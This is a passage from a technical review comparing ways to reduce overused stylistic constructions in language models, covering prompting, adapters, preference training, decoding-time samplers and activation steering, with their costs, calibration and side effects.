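To resolve the disagreement, researchers need to compare all the methods directly on one tic. They would take several instruction-tuned open models that overuse the denial-and-upgrade construction and test a written instruction, best-of-6 selection, rewriting, an SFT adapter and at least two kinds of steering, including an ordinary difference-of-means vector and a trained method such as PSR. All the trained methods would learn from the same pairs of emphatic and plain sentences, and the researchers would spend the same effort tuning each method.

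The test prompts would include some that call for a correction, such as a patient's mistaken belief about where a pain comes from. Raters who don't know which method produced a text would mark every correction, whatever its wording, and judge whether the context called for it and whether the answer still contained the necessary facts. This would reveal both evasion and the loss of useful corrections, which Boggia's detector can't do.

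A fair comparison would also adjust each method until it produced about the same density of corrections, ideally the human rate. Otherwise, a method could look gentler because it had removed less. The samples would also need to be much larger than Boggia's. At a rate of 12 per 10,000 words, researchers would need about 83,000 words to find 100 corrections, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10%. That is roughly 170 answers of 500 words for each method and model, and more if corrections cluster in the same answers.

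The same models should also be tested for toxicity. If steering worked best on toxicity but an instruction or adapter worked better on the construction, the reversal that Macocco and colleagues found would be specific to toxicity rather than a general feature of removal. If steering worked best on both, developers would have a good reason to use it for style even on instruction-tuned models. If the instruction matched every other method, most users would have little reason to try anything else for a tic they can name.

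## Cost and adjustability: changing the model once or intervening in every answer

Two methods that reduce a tic equally well may still differ in how much computing they need and how easily they can be adjusted later. Training changes the weights once. Each answer then takes about as much computing as before, but changing the result usually means training again. A sampler or steering vector acts on every answer, so the operator can vary its strength between requests, but each answer takes extra computing. An adapter can work either way, depending on whether the developer merges it into the model.

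Boggia rates the methods as follows:

| Method | Cost | Controllability | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the training data | Low to medium | None while the model runs | Slow feedback |
| Low-rank adapter | Low | High (detachable, scalable) | Content drift |
| Preference optimisation | Medium | Same for all requests | Changes the base model's behaviour |
| Decoding-time control | Medium, in every answer | High, reversible | Less fluent text, brittleness |
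| Activation steering | Very low | High, continuous | Entanglement with wanted behaviour, weak guarantees |
| Written instruction | Negligible | Local only | Training habits override it |

The ratings are his own judgement, and he did not time or price any of the methods. The cost column also mixes one-time expenses with expenses that recur in every answer. He gives decoding-time control a single rating of "medium", which covers PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE, but Krause and colleagues found that GeDi takes 1.6 times as long per token as the plain model and PPLM takes 52 times as long. He also expects habits learned in training to override a written instruction, yet the two larger Claude models in his test followed the instruction completely.

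### What it costs to intervene in every answer

The backtracking sampler deletes text and writes it again, so the model does more work for each finished token. Paech and colleagues measured how many tokens per second it could deliver on one Nvidia H100 graphics card with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. The computing time per token was therefore

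$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.69} \approx 3.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1 - 0.96} = 25$$

times the usual amount.

Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, because most people would never ban so many patterns. Their program also requests text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete, so the model may write well past a banned phrase before the program finds it. A short list should add much less overhead. If a 500-token answer contains one banned five-token phrase and the program checks every 20 tokens, as in the published settings, it would discard at most 24 tokens, or about 5% of the answer, and would need a little time to restart.

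Choosing the best of six answers requires the model to write six times as much text, although it can read the prompt once for all six. Rewriting a draft roughly doubles the amount of text. Both methods also delay the first word the user sees, which can't appear until the program has chosen an answer or the model has finished the draft.

A written instruction lengthens the prompt, but this adds little time because a model processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. With one request at a time, the first token appeared after 45 milliseconds, and the model averaged about 15 milliseconds per token. It therefore processed the whole problem in roughly the time it needed to generate three tokens. On these figures, a one-line instruction adds almost no time, but a long list adds a noticeable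 amount. At four tokens each, 1,000 banned phrases would add 4,000 tokens to every prompt, eight times the length of a 500-token answer.

Xu and colleagues' test mainly measured how much steering reduces throughput. They used vectors of zeros, which leave the text unchanged but require the same calculations as real ones. The table shows the reduction for short answers (up to 128 tokens) and long ones (up to 2,048).

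| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Many requests, short | Many requests, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All 28 layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors, all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

Boggia's description of the overhead as "very low" is fair for a busy server that steers one layer, but less so for someone running a small model alone. Jin and colleagues found that fixed vectors added a negligible delay to Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their own method, FLAS, recalculates the steering adjustment at every token and slows generation. They expect the extra time per token to fall to between 18 and 30% with better software, which they have not yet written.

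The choice of software can affect speed far more than the steering vector does. When producing many long answers, two older steering libraries generated 653 and 317 tokens per second, compared with 7,563 for vLLM without steering. Switching from vLLM to one of these libraries would reduce throughput by 91 to 96%, about as much as using the backtracking sampler with its longest list.

Preparing a vector is also cheap. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) puts the preparation for its method at about 15 minutes of computation.

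### Serving one adapter or many

A merged adapter adds no computation at run time, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) confirms that a server running a single adapted model is no slower than before. A server does need extra computation when it has to apply different adapters to different requests.

In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this delay for batches of 256 requests. When the number of different adapters in the batch rose from 8 to 128, the time for each generation step rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. These times more than doubled partly because vLLM reserves as much work for each adapter as the whole batch would need. An adapter that serves ten requests gets sixteen blocks of work when it needs only one. Reserving only as much as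 the busiest adapter needed cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%.

Using separate adapters for speeches, articles and emails would add little overhead. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports minimal overhead from three adapters, even on consumer graphics cards. The overhead would be much more noticeable if a company had an adapter for each customer. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes servers that hold thousands of adapters, and finds that running adapters of very different ranks together also degrades performance.

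Li and colleagues' main remedy is to switch off a request's adapter partway through the answer and finish with the original model. This raised the number of requests served per second by up to 3 times but lowered average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Their tasks were maths, coding, medicine and science, where the first few tokens can sometimes determine how the rest of the answer develops. The method would be a poor choice for controlling style, because Peng and colleagues found that redundant corrections tend to come late in an answer, when the adapter might already be off.

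### When training pays for itself

Training costs less than intervening in every answer once the model has written enough answers:

$$\text{answers} \times \text{cost per answer} \times (\text{multiplier} - 1) > \text{one-off cost}$$

The multiplier is the cost of an answer with the intervention divided by its ordinary cost. Suppose that training costs \$500 in total, that an ordinary answer costs \$0.001, and that the alternative is the backtracking sampler with 1,000 patterns. Training then pays after

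$$\frac{500}{0.001 \times (3.2 - 1)} \approx 227{,}000 \text{ answers}$$

The prices are assumptions, but the same prices give a useful comparison between methods:

| Alternative to training | Multiplier | Answers before training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler, 8,000 patterns | 25 | 21,000 |
| Best of six answers | 6 | 100,000 |
| Sampler, 1,000 patterns | 3.2 | 227,000 |
| Rewriting every draft | 2 | 500,000 |
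| Steering all layers on a busy server | 1.07 | about 7 million |

These figures assume that the trained model runs at its original speed. If the developer serves the adapter separately, the extra computation reduces the saving.

Most of the one-off cost is likely to be human work. Checking Boggia's 797 training pairs at two minutes each would take about 27 hours, or roughly \$530 at \$20 an hour. Computing can cost much less. Generating 2,000 stories with the sampler to collect data for FTPO would cost \$50, even at 25 times the ordinary price.

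An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so the developer has to pay for training again when a new base model replaces the old one. If that happens every six months, a service has to produce about 1,250 answers a day to recover the \$500 before the next replacement. Someone who asks for 20 answers a day would need 31 years, so for one person the sampler or a rewrite is almost always cheaper than training.

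### What access each method needs

Many users can't choose on cost alone, because they don't control the model.

| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Written instruction | A prompt |
| Rewriting a draft | A second request to any model |
| Best of six | Several requests and a program that counts the tic |
| Logit bias | A setting for token scores |
| Backtracking sampler | Scores for the likeliest tokens, and a way to restart from a partial answer |
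| Supervised fine-tuning or DPO | The weights, or a provider's training service |
| FTPO | The weights and a custom training program |
| Activation steering | The weights and software that can change activations |

Users of a commercial chat window can use the methods in the first two rows, and can do the third by hand. Programmers who use a commercial model through its API may have more options. Paech and colleagues wrote a version of the sampler that works with any service that follows OpenAI's completion format and returns scores for the most likely tokens. Their published settings request the top 20 candidates at each position. If a service returns only finished text, the sampler has no alternative tokens to choose from when it goes back.

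Some models can also be trained without access to their weights. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. However, a customer who trains a model this way may not get a setting to adjust the strength of the change, and would then lose the adapter's main advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

Providers offer different features and sometimes change them, so before choosing a method, a customer should check the current documentation to see whether the service returns token scores, can continue a partial answer and allows fine-tuning.

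### Scaling an adapter by genre

In theory, an operator can set a construction's density anywhere between the original model's rate and zero by reducing the adapter scale $\alpha$. Boggia tested five values with his Italian adapter, generating six answers to each of two prompts per genre. The table shows the density of the denial-and-upgrade construction per 10,000 words.

| Adapter scale | Oratory | Promotional | Argument | Overall |
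|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 | 55.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| 1.00 (full) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Human rate | about 14 | not measured | about 12 | |

The overall density falls at every step, and at $\alpha = 0.75$ the rate for argument almost exactly matches the human rate. But the same setting removes the construction from speeches. Boggia estimates that speeches would need a scale of about 0.4, which he did not test. An operator therefore needs a different scale for each genre, and can't calibrate one for promotional text without a human rate to aim for.

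The density in promotional text rises from 68.5 with the adapter off to 96.0 at $\alpha = 0.25$. Boggia takes this as evidence that a weak adapter setting can disturb a genre's style before a stronger one corrects it. That may be right, since a partial change in weights need not produce a partial change in style, but the samples are too small to tell. If the 12 promotional texts at each setting averaged 400 words, they would contain about 33 occurrences with the adapter off and 46 at $\alpha = 0.25$, a difference that chance could easily account for.

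The match for argument is just as uncertain. On the same assumption, it is based on about six occurrences, so the true density could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 17, or even further from the target. The experiment shows that intermediate settings produce intermediate results on average, but an operator would need far more text to find out whether 0.75 is the right value for argument.

### Asking for a suppressed phrase

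A good setting should suppress a phrase in ordinary writing but still allow it when a user wants it. Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for a 500-word story that used a given banned phrase exactly three times. The backtracking sampler did best with a ban strength of $s = 0.4$, which removed 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories and fully allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

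This means an operator doesn't have to choose between banning a phrase and tolerating it. The best value is somewhat surprising, though, because in the tapestry example a strength of 0.4 would already make "Mural" more likely than "Tapestry". An explicit demand for the phrase probably makes the model even more certain of it than the essay topic did.

Ban strength is harder to use for calibration, because a small change can turn a word from the only candidate into an impossible one. "It's not X, it's Y" appears at 6.3 times the human rate, so the operator would need to remove 84% of its uses to match that rate. The sampler removed close to that share, 90%, at 0.4, but the test used mostly words and short phrases, and constructions may respond differently. The prompts also named the phrase outright, whereas a patient who has misunderstood the cause of a pain needs a correction but doesn't ask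 for one by name.

### How steadily steering responds to its coefficient

Advocates of steering often describe it as a dial. Wang and colleagues, for example, claim that Causal-Steer gives continuous and linear control. If that held in general, a developer could measure how often a tic appears at two settings of the steering coefficient $c$ and calculate the setting that matches the rate in human writing.

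A simple calculation shows why the response is unlikely to be linear. Suppose each step of steering lowers the logit of "not" by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The table shows the probability of "not" in a context where the model could easily continue another way, and in one where a denial is almost certain.

| Steps of steering | Optional denial | Expected denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 95% |
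| 1 | 20% | 87% |
| 2 | 8% | 72% |
| 3 | 3% | 49% |

The first step halves the optional denial and barely affects the expected one. This is partly good, because the reader is more likely to need an expected denial. But the effect of a coefficient therefore depends on the prompts, so a value tuned on advertisements may be wrong for medical questions.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effect of the steering coefficient for a simplified model and tested their predictions on eleven language models. As the coefficient grew, the probability of most single words related to the target concept rose and then fell, while a few words came to hold most of the probability. The coefficient at which the probability peaked depended on the prompt. The share of answers that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. With a very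 large coefficient, the next-word probabilities no longer depended on the prompt.

They also calculated the damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Near zero, the extra loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2} V c^2$$

where $V$ is larger when the vector affects the likely next words more unequally. Halving the coefficient should therefore cut the damage to about a quarter. This favours gentle calibration over complete removal. The theory has a limit that matters here, however, since it assumes that each concept has its own set of words. "Joy" roughly fits that assumption, but "not X, but Y" can contain any words.

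Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a less steady response. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. For most behaviours, expression of the trait peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell sharply as the coefficient rose. Results for formatting habits varied widely. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than the baseline for capital letters. The distance between the positive and negative examples' activations didn't predict how well a vector would work ($r = -0.045$), so a developer has to test each one.

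These results are compatible if steering behaves well only over a limited range. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a range for emotions. The effect grew steadily with the steering coefficient, but behaviour changed at one threshold and the text collapsed at a higher one, with a useful range in between. A coefficient of about 0.005 was a safe starting value for all the models. At 0.03, Qwen2.5 models began to insert Chinese words that matched the emotion.

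All three studies mainly tested whether a model could be made to express something. Reducing a tic means steering in the opposite direction, and Bas and Novak cite research in which models were often easier to steer in one direction than the other. Nobody has yet published a curve showing how a style tic's density changes with a negative steering coefficient.

*DIAL* (2026) tries to build a more reliable dial by training on intermediate strengths. It starts from *classifier-free guidance*, which compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without a written instruction and combines them:

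$$P_g \propto P_{\text{without}}^{\,1-g} \times P_{\text{with}}^{\,g}$$

At $g = 0$ the instruction has no effect, at 1 it has the same effect as in an ordinary prompt, and above 1 its effect is stronger. Suppose that "not" has a probability of 40% without an instruction to avoid denials and 20% with it. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the probability of "not" is about 29% at $g = 0.5$ and about 9% at $g = 2$.

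Guidance needs two passes through the model for every token. A small steering adapter, trained to imitate guidance at levels from 0.5 to 2, needs only one. Scores for the target concept rose consistently with the level, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model kept 96 to 99% of its throughput. This is the best evidence so far that steering strength can be adjusted steadily with little extra computation, and the adapter also works with instructions it has not seen before. But the reported tests cover concepts, personas and checkable instructions such as output formats. They don't test whether the adapter can make a model use a construction as often as people do.

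### Calibrating by genre, user or request

Calibrating for genre matters most, because the rates Boggia reports for human writing range from 1.2 per 10,000 words in encyclopedia articles to 17.2 in argumentative essays. An adjustable control can match these rates only if a person or program first identifies the genre and looks up the setting. This is difficult when a text mixes genres, such as a speech that explains a scientific result.

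Training may be better suited to matching the human rate in each genre, even though it has no adjustable setting. The model can infer from the prompt what kind of text it is writing, so a dataset with the human rate in each genre could teach it to vary its own. Boggia trained only on plain sentences, so his pilot doesn't test this idea.

It is easier to serve individual users by storing a setting for each one than by storing a separate model. A million adapters the size of Boggia's, at 250 MB each, would need 250 TB, and the server would slow down whenever a batch mixed many of them. A million vectors the size of StyleVector's would need only 10 GB. If users differ only in how much of one tic they tolerate, they can share one adapter or vector, and the service only has to store one number per user.

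For a single request, the human rate isn't a very useful target. A 500-word essay at 12 corrections per 10,000 words contains 0.6 on average, and if corrections occur independently, about 55% of such essays contain none. An operator could reach the right average by adding "avoid this construction" to only some requests, but readers would then get some essays full of corrections and others without any. A single answer is better judged by whether each correction has a purpose. Adjusting $\alpha$, $s$ or $c$ can't inform the model that this patient believes the pain comes from the back, but an operator can instruct it in writing to correct mistaken beliefs and leave out all other denials.

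## What else changes when the style changes

A method that reduces a tic will probably change other things too, whatever strength the operator chooses. Suppose a program that assists doctors stops writing needless corrections. If it also omits a fact that a correction used to include, the meaning has changed. It has lost ability if it gets more dosage calculations wrong, and variety if all its answers begin to sound alike. Other behaviour might also shift, such as how confident it sounds or how many questions it asks.

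Each of these changes needs its own test. Developers have to check the facts in the answers to detect changed meaning, including the content drift that Boggia fears adapters may cause. They can detect lost ability with exams such as MMLU, and some loss of variety with word counts. Shifts in other behaviour are easy to miss, because developers first have to guess which behaviours to check.

### Asking for one style changes others

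Even a written style instruction has side effects. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer in one of 12 styles, using prompts such as "Please be concise in your response." A judge model compared each answer with one written without the style request and picked the one that showed more of a given trait. If the request had no effect on that trait, the judge would pick the styled answer about half the time. It picked the concise answer as more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons, and as more helpful in 23.2%.

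The researchers then tried to restore the lost expertise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often the judge preferred the styled answer to the neutral one on each trait.

| Intervention | More concise | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for concision | 81.2% | 28.1% |
| Prompt asks for expertise | 47.9% | 70.9% |
| Prompt asks for both | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| Prompt asks for concision, plus a steering vector for expertise | 36.7% | 66.0% |

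Adding a request for concision to the request for expertise hardly changed the result. The steering vector restored slightly less expertise and made the answers even less concise.

Some of the apparent loss of expertise may reflect model judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Removing a tic is also a much narrower change than asking for concision. But the plain version of an emphatic sentence is usually shorter, so developers should check whether readers find the plainer answers less expert.

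### How steering one behaviour affects 66 others

Cho and colleagues used a prompt to get concise answers, so their results don't show what a steering vector for concision would do. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, directly measured the side effects of steering for 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and taking the initiative. They built difference-of-means vectors for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept only those that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors respectively.

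With each vector, the model answered 96 prompts at five steering coefficients, four times each. The researchers chose the coefficients from the range in which the text didn't break down. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a straight line to show how the second behaviour's score changed as they steered the first more strongly.

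After correction for multiple comparisons, 33 to 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, depending on the model, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole usable range of coefficients, but random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. The scores mostly followed the fitted lines, so steering half as far should roughly halve the side effects.

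One pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the effects. It ranged from vectors that made the model elaborate, take more initiative and explain in more depth to vectors that made it terse. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so the pattern involves more than longer answers.

A vector built from emphatic sentences and their shorter plain versions could pick up this pattern too, and the steered model might then explain less. Matching the lengths of the two versions would help but wouldn't remove every side effect. About half of the significant effects stayed largely the same when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern. Steering can also change how readily a model refuses harmful requests, even when the vector is unrelated to safety.

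All these figures depend on scores from a judge model. A second judge model's scores were close to the first's (a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers it rescored), but blind human ratings matched the judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. People might therefore notice fewer of these side effects, or different ones.

### Why comparing vectors doesn't predict side effects

An obvious precaution is to compare a style vector with vectors for traits the developer wants to keep, such as confidence. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*:

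$$\cos(v_A, v_B) = \frac{v_A \cdot v_B}{\lVert v_A \rVert\,\lVert v_B \rVert}$$

The similarity between two traits is the same in either order, but their side effects on each other often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs, so a single score for both directions will be wrong for one of them. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

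Their own forecast uses a vector for the behaviour being steered and a *probe* for the behaviour that might change. The probe is a simple formula that estimates, from the activations at a later layer, how strongly a behaviour is present. The researchers also fitted a matrix $P$ that predicts how a change at the steered layer will look at that later layer. The forecast effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is

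$$(P v_A) \cdot u_B$$

where $u_B$ is the probe for B. The following numbers are invented, and to keep the example simple, $P$ leaves vectors unchanged.

| Probe | Steer towards thoroughness, $v = (1, 0)$ | Steer towards disclosing uncertainty, $v = (1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness, $u = (1, -2)$ | +1 | −1 |
| Disclosing uncertainty, $u = (1, 1)$ | +1 | +2 |

The two vectors have a positive cosine similarity (0.71), which wrongly suggests that steering towards either behaviour would increase the other. The probes give the correct signs because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that best detects it.

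Fitting the probes and the matrix took 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the full measurements. For the tenth of side effects it forecast to be largest, the method predicted the direction correctly in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A simple list of the behaviours that usually change most predicted the size of an effect better than the method did. A developer could use the forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the tests.

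### Ability and fluency under steering

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the SteerScope test suite and compared 23 methods, including written prompts, LoRA adapters and SFT, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. As in AxBench, the methods had to work a concept into answers to unrelated requests. Eleven measures of side effects covered fluency, relevance to the request, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias and safety.

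Stronger steering generally caused more damage, averaged over the eleven measures. On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a tailored written prompt also did more damage than the prompt did. One example is PSR, which had beaten prompting on AxBench. On the larger model, its all-layer version raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

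The table gives results for the smaller model on English prompts. All three scores run from 0 to 2, and the changes are relative to the unmodified model.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
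| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The adapter and FLAS expressed the concept about equally strongly, so their side effects are easy to compare. FLAS lost more than twice as much relevance and five times as much fluency as the adapter. The simple vector's fluency fell by nearly as much as its concept score rose.

For style correction, the fluency results are probably more useful than the relevance results, because forcing an unrelated concept into an answer makes it less relevant almost by definition, while removing a needless correction doesn't. On Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance than on English ones, and 9 lost more fluency. A developer who adjusts a vector on English text should therefore check it again in every language the model will use.

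Steering for a shorter time may reduce the damage. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short span beginning at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the control achieved by steering throughout the answer, and preserved more general ability. Early steering changes the first words, which influence the rest. Steering a short span also worked on the format of a final answer that followed reasoning. This is encouraging for style, but redundant corrections tend to appear late in an answer, and someone would have to test whether early steering still prevents them.

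### How much an adapter forgets

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as the drop in a model's accuracy on its original domain after training on a new one. It cites earlier studies in which LoRA usually, but not always, caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

Recent measurements show that the learning rate matters a great deal. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attached rank-1 adapters to the attention output matrices of GPT-2 Large and trained them for five epochs on about 200,000 tokens of medical abstracts. The perplexities below (lower is better) measure how well the model predicts text written by people, so a model can't score well by producing repetitive output.

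| Learning rate | Perplexity on medical text | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| 0.0003 | −3.2% | +0.1% | −0.1 points |
| 0.001 | −7.4% | +1.1% | −1.2 points |
| 0.01 | −7.7% | +10.4% | −4.7 points |

Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 hardly improved the medical predictions but made the Wikipedia predictions much worse. A developer who raises the learning rate to teach a style should therefore also check the model's predictions on ordinary text.

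Training on one subject after another did more harm. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first round of training improved predictions of medical text by 9.8%. After training on seven more subjects, the model's predictions of medical text were 22.6% worse than the original model's. A lower rank didn't prevent this. Predictions for the earlier subjects ended up 14.5% worse on average at rank 2 and 11.9% worse at rank 8. Yao and colleagues were promoting a rival method that rescales existing weights, so they had little reason to find the best settings for LoRA. Still, someone correcting several tics would be wise to train a separate adapter for each from the original model, or one adapter on all of them together.

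Training can also use less of an adapter's capacity than its chosen rank suggests. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) measures *effective rank*, which is lower when a few directions account for most of an adapter's change to the weights. For example, a rank-2 adapter with 90% of its strength in one direction has an effective rank of about 1.4. Rank-896 adapters trained on a mixture of maths, translation and Hausa instructions had an effective rank of only 361. These adapters were attached to the down-projection matrices, which are in a different part of each layer from the attention matrices that Yao and colleagues adapted. The models and data differed too, so the two studies don't show which matrices are safer to adapt.

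| Adapter | Perplexity on training mixture | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| Three tightly restricted designs | 9.7 to 11.5 | 13.0 to 13.2 |
| LoRA trained to use its rank more evenly | 4.53 | 14.65 |

The restricted designs forgot less mainly because they learned less. Adding a loss term that spread the change over more directions improved both scores, though the gain was less clear in some settings.

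A small style adapter will probably cause less forgetting than these figures suggest. Yao's adapters and Sawada and Goyal's were trained on new subjects or languages, while a style adapter mostly changes the choice among phrasings the model can already produce. It may also be trained on less text. If the plain sentences in Boggia's training set averaged 50 tokens, his three epochs covered about 120,000 tokens, compared with a million in Yao and colleagues' medical experiment. But an adapter trained on a few hundred similar sentences could reproduce their promotional subject matter or short length in other answers.

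The most relevant evidence comes from the FTPO adapters, which learned to suppress tics and showed no consistent loss on MMLU. Boggia could easily test his own adapter by running the same questions with it on and off.

### What takes the place of a suppressed pattern

When a method makes one word less likely, other words have to become more likely. Suppose a model names its heroine Elara in 60% of stories, Nadia in 20%, and each of twenty other names in 1%. If an operator bans "Elara" and the other names keep their relative odds, Nadia's share rises to

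$$\frac{0.20}{1 - 0.60} = 50\%$$

The model no longer uses any of the banned names, but the ban has led it to name the heroine Nadia in half of its stories.

Training on several alternatives, as FTPO does, should spread the probability more widely, but it also makes those alternatives more likely. Paech and colleagues found that, with the default settings, the logits of chosen tokens rose by 1.23 on average, while those of tokens outside the pairs fell by 0.26. This made the chosen tokens about 4.4 times as likely relative to those other tokens ($e^{1.49} \approx 4.4$). If the same few alternatives recur throughout the training data, the model could start to overuse them.

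A model that stops using one word may use a near-synonym instead. If "tapestry" falls from 8 uses per 10,000 words to none and "mosaic" rises from 1 to 8, the combined rate only falls from 9 to 8. Whether that matters depends on how often people use the new word, and ten synonyms that each appeared at the human rate wouldn't bother readers.

Paech and colleagues' main results don't include a count of the expressions that became more common. Their measure of lexical diversity can't replace that count, because it is partly based on variety within windows of 500 tokens. If the same new name appeared in every story, the measure would hardly change, because each story would have used some name anyway.

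The best way to find substitutes is to repeat the search that found the original tics. Paech and colleagues' software compares a model's word and phrase frequencies with those in human writing. Running it again on the corrected model would show which expressions had become more frequent and now exceeded the human rate. Finding substitute sentence constructions also requires human readers, because a search pattern for "not X, but Y" can't find a construction nobody anticipated.

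### Comparing side effects at equal suppression

For style tics, Paech and colleagues' 8,000-pattern test comes closest to comparing side effects at equal suppression, because FTPO and DPO removed almost the same share of the patterns. But it compares only two ways of training an adapter. Yang and colleagues tested far more methods, each at several strengths, but they tested adding concepts and didn't include DPO or decoding-time control. None of these studies compares all five families at equal suppression.

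Until someone does, the backtracking sampler seems least likely to change anything outside its target, at least for fixed words and phrases. If an answer contains no banned pattern, the sampler leaves it exactly as the model wrote it. Adapters, ordinary steering vectors and written instructions act on every answer, including those without the tic, though the SteerScope results suggest that written instructions have comparatively mild side effects. The sampler loses much of this advantage when it targets sentence constructions, because it also removes corrections that readers need.

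A fair test would run every method at several strengths on the same model and the same tic. Researchers could then plot each side effect against the share of the tic removed and compare the methods at the same points, such as 50% removal and the level at which the model uses the tic as often as people do.

Researchers could train an extra adapter on plain text chosen without regard to the tic, to measure how much fine-tuning changes by itself. They could also compare two separate sets of answers from the unmodified model to measure how much answers vary by chance.

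The ability tests also need enough questions. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 60%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

A test of that size would often miss a real loss of two points. Giving both versions the same questions and comparing their results on each one would make the test more sensitive.

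Finally, the test should include many prompts where the unmodified model never uses the tic, such as requests for a recipe or code. The method has nothing to remove from those answers, so any change beyond ordinary variation between runs is a side effect.

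## Whether several methods should be combined

Combining methods could let each one act more gently, which should reduce its side effects. It could also add one method's side effects to another's. Boggia believes that no single method is enough and recommends a stack of them:

1. Curate the training data.
2. Train a detachable adapter with SFT on plain answers, under a constraint that preserves their content.
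3. Let operators adjust the adapter scale.
4. Keep decoding-time control or activation steering for single requests that need a different setting.

Boggia would judge the result by comparing its density in each genre with the human rate, by checking meaning and facts, and by having people rate whether the corrections suit the text. The combination leaves out preference optimisation, which failed in his pilot, and the written instruction, although he calls that the right first step elsewhere. He tested the instruction and the adapter only separately.

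The argument for combining methods is that they act at different stages, some during training and others while the model generates text, and fail in different ways. If their failures were independent, two methods that each missed 20% of cases would together miss only 4%.

In practice, the methods may miss many of the same sentences. A sentence such as "More than a course, this is a journey" could get past a data filter, an adapter and a sampler that all relied on the same search patterns. Combining methods would help more if developers based them on different evidence, for example search patterns for one and human labels for another.

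### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company used several remedies against one verbal tic. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in odd metaphors.

The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in other answers.

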